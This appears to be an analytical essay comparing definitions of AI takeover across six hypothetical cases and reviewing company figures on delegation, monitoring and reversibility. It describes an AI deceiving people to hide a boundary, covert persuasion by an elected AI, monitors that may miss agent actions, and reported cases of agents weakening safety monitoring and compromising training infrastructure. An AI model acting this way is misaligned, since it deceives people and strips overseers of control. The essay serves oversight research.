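The case of the lawful owners comes from a reader's comment on Joe Carlsmith's notes about what it would take to solve the alignment problem. The reader asked him to imagine that AI systems get legal rights, join society and gradually acquire the vast majority of its wealth, political power and social status. Most of them have alien goals, but they can hold office, and most humans regard them as people. Many humans upload their minds to computers, expand their abilities and stop calling themselves human. The reader asked whether this was an AI takeover, whether it was a bad one, and whether the humans were disempowered.

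Carlsmith replied that a takeover is any scenario in which AI systems that aren't directly descended from human minds end up with most of the power or resources, even if the humans live very well. So he first needed to know how much power the uploads had. If the other AI systems held most of it, he would call the outcome a takeover and the humans disempowered.

Carlsmith left open whether it would be a bad takeover. He counts a takeover as bad if the AI systems strongly violate cooperative norms, for instance by using violence or breaking laws, or if the future that results has very little value. The owners have behaved well, so the answer depends on how valuable a future their alien goals would produce, which the reader hadn't specified. If that future were nearly worthless, Carlsmith would call the takeover bad and the AI systems misaligned, though he saw a case for reserving "misaligned"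 for systems that seize power uncooperatively. He added that the reader's comments had moved him slightly towards focusing on uncooperative takeovers.

The rule about descent can give odd results. Suppose uploads hold 30% of all power, other AI systems 45%, and biological humans 25%. The other AI systems hold less than half, so there has been no takeover. The uploads might then spend a century rewriting their own minds until they were as alien as anything built in a laboratory. That still wouldn't count as a takeover, because their ancestry wouldn't have changed, though Carlsmith could still call that future bad.

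People can also lose their share of the world without getting any poorer. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and theirs grows by 10% a year while people's grows by 3%. After $t$ years, the ratio of AI wealth to human wealth is

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.03}\right)^{t}$$

The ratio of AI-owned to human-owned wealth reaches 1 after about 70 years and 99 after about 140. By then people own 1% of everything, though together they are more than 60 times as rich as at the start. If the baker sold her shop to an AI at a good price, she consented to that sale, but nobody asked her about the combined result of all such sales.

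An average can also hide large differences between people. Borretti describes a future in which even AI short of superintelligence automates almost all jobs, so that all income comes from capital or welfare. A person's position in life then depends on what she owned when jobs were automated. "People thrive" might be true of humanity as a whole but false of people who owned little, such as renters.

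### Four definitions, six cases

The six cases are classified differently under four criteria. Carlsmith's definition of takeover depends on who holds most of the power. The 2021 comparison of takeover stories also required the AI's goals to be undesirable by human standards. Bales's "disenfranchisement" means that humanity has lost its influence over civilisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that AI systems be beyond anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

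| | Takeover (AIs hold most power) | Takeover (AIs decide and have bad goals) | Disenfranchisement | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful owners | Yes, unless uploads hold enough | Depends on the goals | Largely | Perhaps |
| Watchman | Unclear | No, if people endorse the bans | Partly | Yes |
| Elected AI | Probably | Depends on the goals | Not strictly | Not on paper |
| Hidden reserve | Yes | Depends on the goals | Yes | Yes |
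| Human commanders | No | No | No | No |
| AI majority | Yes, if power follows votes | Depends on the goals | Largely, if AIs vote together | Perhaps |

The 2021 definition often can't be applied until someone has judged the AI's goals. Bales has a similar difficulty with the AI systems that leave people the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. He finds it hard to decide what to call that outcome without considering how bad it is, because the more undesirable the loss of influence, the more reasonable it seems to call it disempowerment. People normally use the word this way, but it means that two people who agree on every fact about who owns what and who gives the orders can still disagree about whether AI has taken over. Carlsmith's definition avoids this because it lets people decide whether a takeover has happened before they judge how bad it is.

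### Human commanders

The case of the human commanders meets none of the four definitions, since humans are still in charge. Yet the baker may have less say under the commanders than in any other case except the hidden reserve.

Bales thinks a group that uses AI to seize power disempowers everyone else, but he sets this aside as a separate problem from AI takeover. In his notes, Carlsmith considers a borderline case in which some humans help AI systems take over. He doesn't count this as a full AI takeover if those humans end up with a meaningful share of the power and their values roughly intact, although it may be quite bad for other reasons.

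On Borretti's map, this outcome follows from solving intent alignment. An "intent-aligned" AI takes only actions its operator would approve of, while a "value-aligned" one follows an impersonal system of values. If a single intent-aligned superintelligence takes over the world, what happens next depends on its operator's character. Better intent alignment makes the commanders more secure without helping the baker.

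Suppose the last commander dies without a successor, and the AI keeps carrying out the final set of orders. The baker's daily life stays the same, but she now lives in managed coexistence because no living person can change the orders. Bales allows that if AI systems carried out a human plan after humanity was gone, people would in a sense still be directing civilisation. But that kind of direction does little for a living person who had no part in the plan and wants to change it.

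### The watchman

Nobody can stop the watchman, so it fits the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. It is less clear whether the watchman has taken over. It has more force than anyone else but might own nothing except its sensors and weapons, and Carlsmith's definition includes no rule for weighing power against resources. If people endorse the bans, there has been no takeover under the 2021 definition. People's daily lives might also hardly change.

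Two bans can still require a lot of enforcement. Borretti expects an AI in this position to start by putting everyone under constant surveillance and destroying all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. The baker would keep her shop, but she would probably lose her games console because it contains a GPU.

This is containment if the AI can add a third ban, because people then run the rest of their affairs by its permission, which is Sparrow's complaint about kind masters. If the AI can't, it works more like a constitutional clause that nobody can repeal, and the arrangement is closer to partnership.

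A clause of that kind depends on the AI's values, which may change. Borretti points out that stars will go on forming for at least another 100 trillion years, and that an AI which keeps modifying itself might drift from what its makers intended. If the chance of this is one in a million each year, the chance that it happens within a million years is about 63%, and a million years is a tiny fraction of the time stars have left to form. He scorns the usual reply that a superintelligence would obviously be smart enough to prevent it. The reply is better than he allows, because an AI that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. But people would have to accept the reply before switching the AI on, and if they later found it was wrong, they couldn't do anything about it.

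### The elected AI

An AI that wins every election might be manipulating the voters, or it might be very good at the job. Its victories alone don't show which, but it would help to know whether it could still win after governing badly.

Let $g$ be the chance that the AI wins after a good term and $b$ the chance that it wins after a bad one. The difference, $g-b$, roughly measures how much control voters have over it. If a human government wins 80% of the time after a good term and 20% after a bad one, the difference is 60 points, and voters have a fair amount of control. If an AI wins 99% and 98% of the time, the difference is 1 point, and voters have almost none, although the law gives them the same power over both. If the AI never governs badly, nobody can observe $b$. Experiments on persuasion can help estimate it, but only for the kinds of failure they include.

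Bales draws on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that one way to exercise power over people is to shape what they believe and want. An AI could steer civilisation this way without making any official decisions. Bales doesn't call that disenfranchisement, presumably because people still make the decisions, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

Another reader of Carlsmith's notes went further and argued that a superintelligence would be in charge even if people used it only as an adviser, because its advice could transform them and, through them, the world. If so, keeping AI systems out of office would achieve little. The argument seems too broad, since good teachers also transform people and we don't usually say that they rule them. One difference is that a pupil can hear other teachers. A voter who consulted several AI systems with opposed interests would be harder to steer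 than one who heard only the president's side, unless the president was much more persuasive than the rest.

### The hidden reserve

Nobody living in the hidden reserve could fill in its column of the first table correctly. They would say that they elect their own governments, can repeal any law and are free to go where they like, and this would be true of everything they had ever tried.

The AI has a problem only when someone approaches the boundary by accident. Suppose the reserve is the solar system, and astronomers launch a probe towards another star. The AI can let the probe go, turn it back or send false pictures to the people watching. If it lets everything go, it is barely keeping a reserve. If it turns the probe back, people may start to wonder why. To keep both the boundary and the secret, the AI therefore has to deceive people, and it has to do so more as they explore more.

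Borretti's future of separate regions has a similar geography. A superintelligence with its own goals is neither hostile to humans nor careless enough to destroy them, and it leaves for another star. People and AI systems then coexist because they occupy different regions of space. But here people know about the arrangement, and nobody manages them. Whether they could also travel depends on how the AI systems treat visitors. Borretti's epigraph for this future comes from the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who thought we should assume that a beautiful house was built for its owners and not for the mice. The comparison suggests that people might live well in this future only until the AI systems wanted their space.

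The criteria give the same results for the hidden reserve as for the second city. In both cases, people are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, in Bales's terms, and if the AI means well, neither is a takeover under the 2021 definition.

### The AI majority

Whether a supermajority rule would protect people from being outvoted depends on how fast the number of AI voters grows. In the earlier example of a city with a million human voters, one AI and its copies double in number every week.

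| Share of votes needed to change basic rights | When AI voters reach it |
|---|---|
| More than half | Week 20 |
| Two thirds | Week 21 |
| Nine tenths | Week 24 |
| 99% | Week 27 |

Even the strictest of these rules gives people only seven more weeks. A separate human chamber with its own veto would do better.

A majority of votes does not necessarily give the AI systems power, either. If humans own the computers that run the AI voters, they can threaten to switch those voters off before polling day. A few data centre owners might then have the final say, which brings the city closer to rule by human commanders. If the AI systems own the computers too, this is a takeover under Carlsmith's definition.

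### Which criteria do separate work

It is more useful to change one feature of a case and see what else changes than to count how often two criteria go together, because the six cases were picked for being awkward and can't show how often that happens in general.

If the people in the hidden reserve had the final say and the knowledge to use it, they could open the boundary and rewrite the rules, so they would also have reversibility and the ability to leave. People can have the final say without reversibility, or the reverse, mainly when control changes over time. Goertzel's AI nanny has the final say for up to 200 years but must then give it up. The government whose pension staff have all retired has the final say in law but may no longer be able to use it.

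Enforceable standing, bargaining power and the ability to leave also tend to occur together. Rights need a means of enforcement, and people who can withhold their work or move away can make their rights harder to violate. But people may have standing without being useful, since an off switch would protect them even if their work had no value. Bales suggests that AI systems that care about human flourishing could also build institutions to restrain those that don't. People would then be safe without any leverage of their own, but their safety would depend on the goodwill of the stronger group of AI systems.

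Consent is a separate criterion because it concerns how the arrangement began. Suppose the AIs had stolen their property instead of acquiring it lawfully, and then treated people just as well. Wealth, votes and court judgments could all be the same a century later. Carlsmith makes this distinction when he separates uncooperative takeovers from takeovers with bad futures. An AI that broke the law to get its property gives even people born long afterwards a reason to doubt that it will respect theirs.

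Whose good the arrangement serves is also independent of how much power people have. If an AI like Tegmark's zookeeper, whose only goal is to keep some humans, ran the hidden reserve instead, people might become miserable without gaining or losing any power.

Telling the inhabitants of the reserve the truth wouldn't by itself move the boundary or take the final say away from the AI, but they could then refuse their consent and look for something to bargain with. Whether people know the truth doesn't determine which family a case belongs to, but without that knowledge they can't use most of the other protections.

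Whether an arrangement is managed coexistence or partnership therefore depends mostly on who has the final say and who has enforceable standing. If it is managed coexistence, consent, knowledge and whose good is served determine what kind it is and how objectionable it is.

### Why welfare and rights aren't enough

People live well under the lawful owners and in the hidden reserve, and their health and income could be the same in a partnership, just as the three cities might look alike to a visitor. Teslo's objection to handover applies even when people live well. Mowshowitz asks whether AI companies' plans amount to their own AIs taking over the world "for the right reasons". Good reasons might make a takeover welcome, but the AIs would still make the decisions.

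Elon Musk's remarks about pet Labradors also show that people can change how they feel about a future without changing their prediction of it. According to Parekh, Musk feared in 2015 that humans would become AI's pets and has come to accept that future this year, but humans would still be pets in it, even if they were happier.

A defender of welfare as a criterion could reply that governing oneself is part of living well, so a complete measure would give the hidden reserve a lower score. That may be true, but such a measure separates the cases only because it includes who has the final say, and the total can still rise when people lose self-government. Suppose self-government contributes 10 points of a person's 100 and everything else contributes 90. An AI that abolishes self-government and improves everything else by a fifth raises her score to 108.

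Formal rights have the opposite weakness. The lawful owners, the elected AI and the AI majority could all operate under the same constitution, one that lets everybody vote, own property and sue. The third city, where people's standing is real, could have that constitution too. People can lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe without anyone repealing a law.

Some sceptics conclude that legal arrangements with AI systems are pointless. Even without such arrangements, people could control systems weak enough for the law to bind, and systems strong enough to protect people from a superintelligence could also disempower people. This argument leaves out the period that Salib and Goldstein's model covers, when either side might win or lose a war. Supporters of AI rights also hope that AI systems would inherit human norms, so that seizing people's wealth would be as unpopular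 as seizing old people's savings is today. In both cases, the rights depend on something besides the law, either the balance of power or the AI systems' norms.

Even if the watchman AI never signs a charter, people living under it could decide more for themselves than citizens who have a full set of rights but live under an AI that wins every vote.

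## What can be measured now about who decides

Nobody lives in any of the six hard cases yet, but a society moving towards one would probably show signs of it. People would hand over more decisions, check fewer of them and find it harder to take the work back. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes two thresholds. At a "trust handoff", AI systems have become capable enough, and hold enough power, that they could plausibly take over the world if they tried. At a "decision handoff", they make the most important decisions about society in practice, because people approve whatever they propose. People might still be able to refuse, so a decision handoff doesn't have to mean that they have lost the final say, and their approvals alone wouldn't show whether they had.

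### How much work AI companies delegate

The November dispute over handover was largely about what executives want. What their companies already hand over is easier to measure, although most of the figures come from the companies themselves. Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive people, has made this a priority. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines "AI handoff" as the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems. The title of its 23 November report on handoff at frontier AI companies calls for policymakers to have visibility into handoff today.

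OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. In a November sequel, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents also failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

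These agents did much of the work but made few of the decisions. In the September report, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of their output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A success rate also depends on which tasks researchers assign. If researchers started giving agents their hardest problems, the rate might fall even as the agents made more of the decisions.

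Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines this figure as the share of merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude. The figure excludes scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more with those included. Both figures measure who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. People could still make those decisions even if Claude wrote every line.

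One of the company's experiments comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20% of the time.

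In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites the main result, that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated how far AI had automated it. In August Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

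A rating of who "leads" comes closer to measuring who decides than a count of lines does, but the company's own model gave the ratings. Outside checks have begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

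### Who checks the agents

People who delegate decisions stay in charge only if somebody can notice a bad decision and stop it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee its agents and intervene. One monitoring system checks actions before the agents take them. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and, as IT之家 reports, blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review roughly the 50 most urgent, or about one in 2,000, and AI systems or other software handle the rest.

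The low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor misses most of what they try. Anthropic could find out more by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so a monitor's own records aren't enough to show that it works.

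Human review of code is also under strain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but it does show how much more code there is to review. If checking a day's code took an hour in 2024, checking eight times as much would take a whole working day. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. This improves quality, but it also means that people increasingly rely on one AI to check another's work. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

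### What users hand over

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment among ordinary users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. On their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

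One example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her to rank economic needs above wildlife when she doesn't believe that. Or she might be short of time and let it draft her public comment, which then fails to reflect her position. In each case she still has every right to take part in the decision.

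One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from none to severe. The ratings mainly measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what somebody values. The researchers also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user who sent a message the AI had written and later regretted it.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
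|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The risk also varies by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

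Users gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Davidson's scenario in which people choose assistants that flatter them, though Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may like to defer. The share of such conversations in user feedback rose over the year to late 2025, particularly after May. The researchers don't know why, though the kind of person who submits feedback may have changed.

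The true rates of actual disempowerment are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never come back to tell it. For questions of control, the definition of disempowerment is a more important limit. It counts the loss of a skill only if people need that skill in their situation to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a sailor who has GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered. That is sensible for sailors, but a city's engineers might have accurate beliefs and sound values and still have forgotten how to run the pumps. Their conversations with the AI could look healthy until they wanted to run the pumps themselves again.

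### Persuasion in the open and in secret

Whether voters could remove an elected AI depends partly on how well it can change their minds. Conversations with AI systems can shift political opinions, and an AI president could covertly argue against users' views whenever a policy came up in an ordinary chat.

Open and covert persuasion need separate tests. An experiment on open persuasion can compare people's opinions before and after a single conversation. An experiment on covert persuasion would have to run for weeks and compare the opinions of people who use a campaigning chatbot with those of people who use a neutral one.

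A secret campaign by a chatbot might achieve little if few people discuss economic policy with it often enough to hear much of its case. An AI that also wrote people's news and answered their children's homework questions would have many more chances to influence them, and even a small shift could swing a very close election.

Neither experiment would show whether an AI could win re-election after a bad term, because being told about a policy is different from living through its failure. In a closer test, an AI would manage participants' money, lose some of it, and then try to persuade them to keep it on.

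### Could people take the work back?

Suppose two pension departments each let an AI decide 80% of claims. The first still employs twenty officers who decide a sample of claims from scratch every month, while the second has let all its officers retire. Both delegate the same share of work, and their success rates and numbers of complaints may also be the same, but only the first could stop using its AI next week.

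The nearest thing to a real test of whether people can stop AI training took place at OpenAI. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for deployment.

A later restriction had less effect on the total amount of training. On 7 August the company tightened security for its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads the company analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

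Neither episode shows how well the researchers would have managed without their coding agents. Some of the human help they could use instead is already disappearing. Attendance has fallen at office hours that several OpenAI teams set up for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. In a study of its own engineers, Anthropic has raised the question of how to maintain technical expertise.

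Some people hope that the AI systems themselves would preserve people's ability to regain control. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes that any AI people defer to in a dangerous period should leave them in control of longer-run choices, such as how to govern the Earth. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return decisions to people if the systems concluded that taking over had been a mistake by human standards. In that case people would regain power because the AI chose to return it, which would be little evidence of whether they could take it back without the AI's agreement.

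A reader of *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* points out that competence can decay silently. People may go on writing reviews that sound expert long after they have lost the ability to produce equivalent work, and an AI that performs well gives nobody a reason to notice. A test of reversibility would therefore have to make people do the work themselves. Drawing on these sources, it might run as follows:

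1. Outsiders choose a function, such as paying pensions, and fix in advance what starts the test, what ends it and who judges the result. Anthropic names the same requirements for a credible pause in AI development.
2. Officials give the AI an instruction that contradicts its advice, and people check the result with instruments that the AI doesn't operate.
3. Staff then run the function without AI for a set period, starting from raw records instead of the AI's drafts.
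4. The judges check whether the work has really come back to people or has moved to another AI, as the computing power did in August.
5. They repeat the test every year and record how long people take to restore an acceptable service.

The time measured in the last step can show a change that doesn't appear in figures on delegation. Suppose the city stores enough water for three days. Engineers take one day to restore the supply by hand in the first drill, and six days in a drill five years later. The AI has run 90% of the system throughout, but the residents can no longer take back control without running out of water.

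Such drills would be expensive, and a hospital would have to start with a single ward. A pass would be better evidence of people's skills than of the AI's intentions, because a system that meant to keep power might cooperate with every drill. A failure is easier to interpret, because engineers who can't restore the water while the AI lets them try couldn't do it if the AI resisted.
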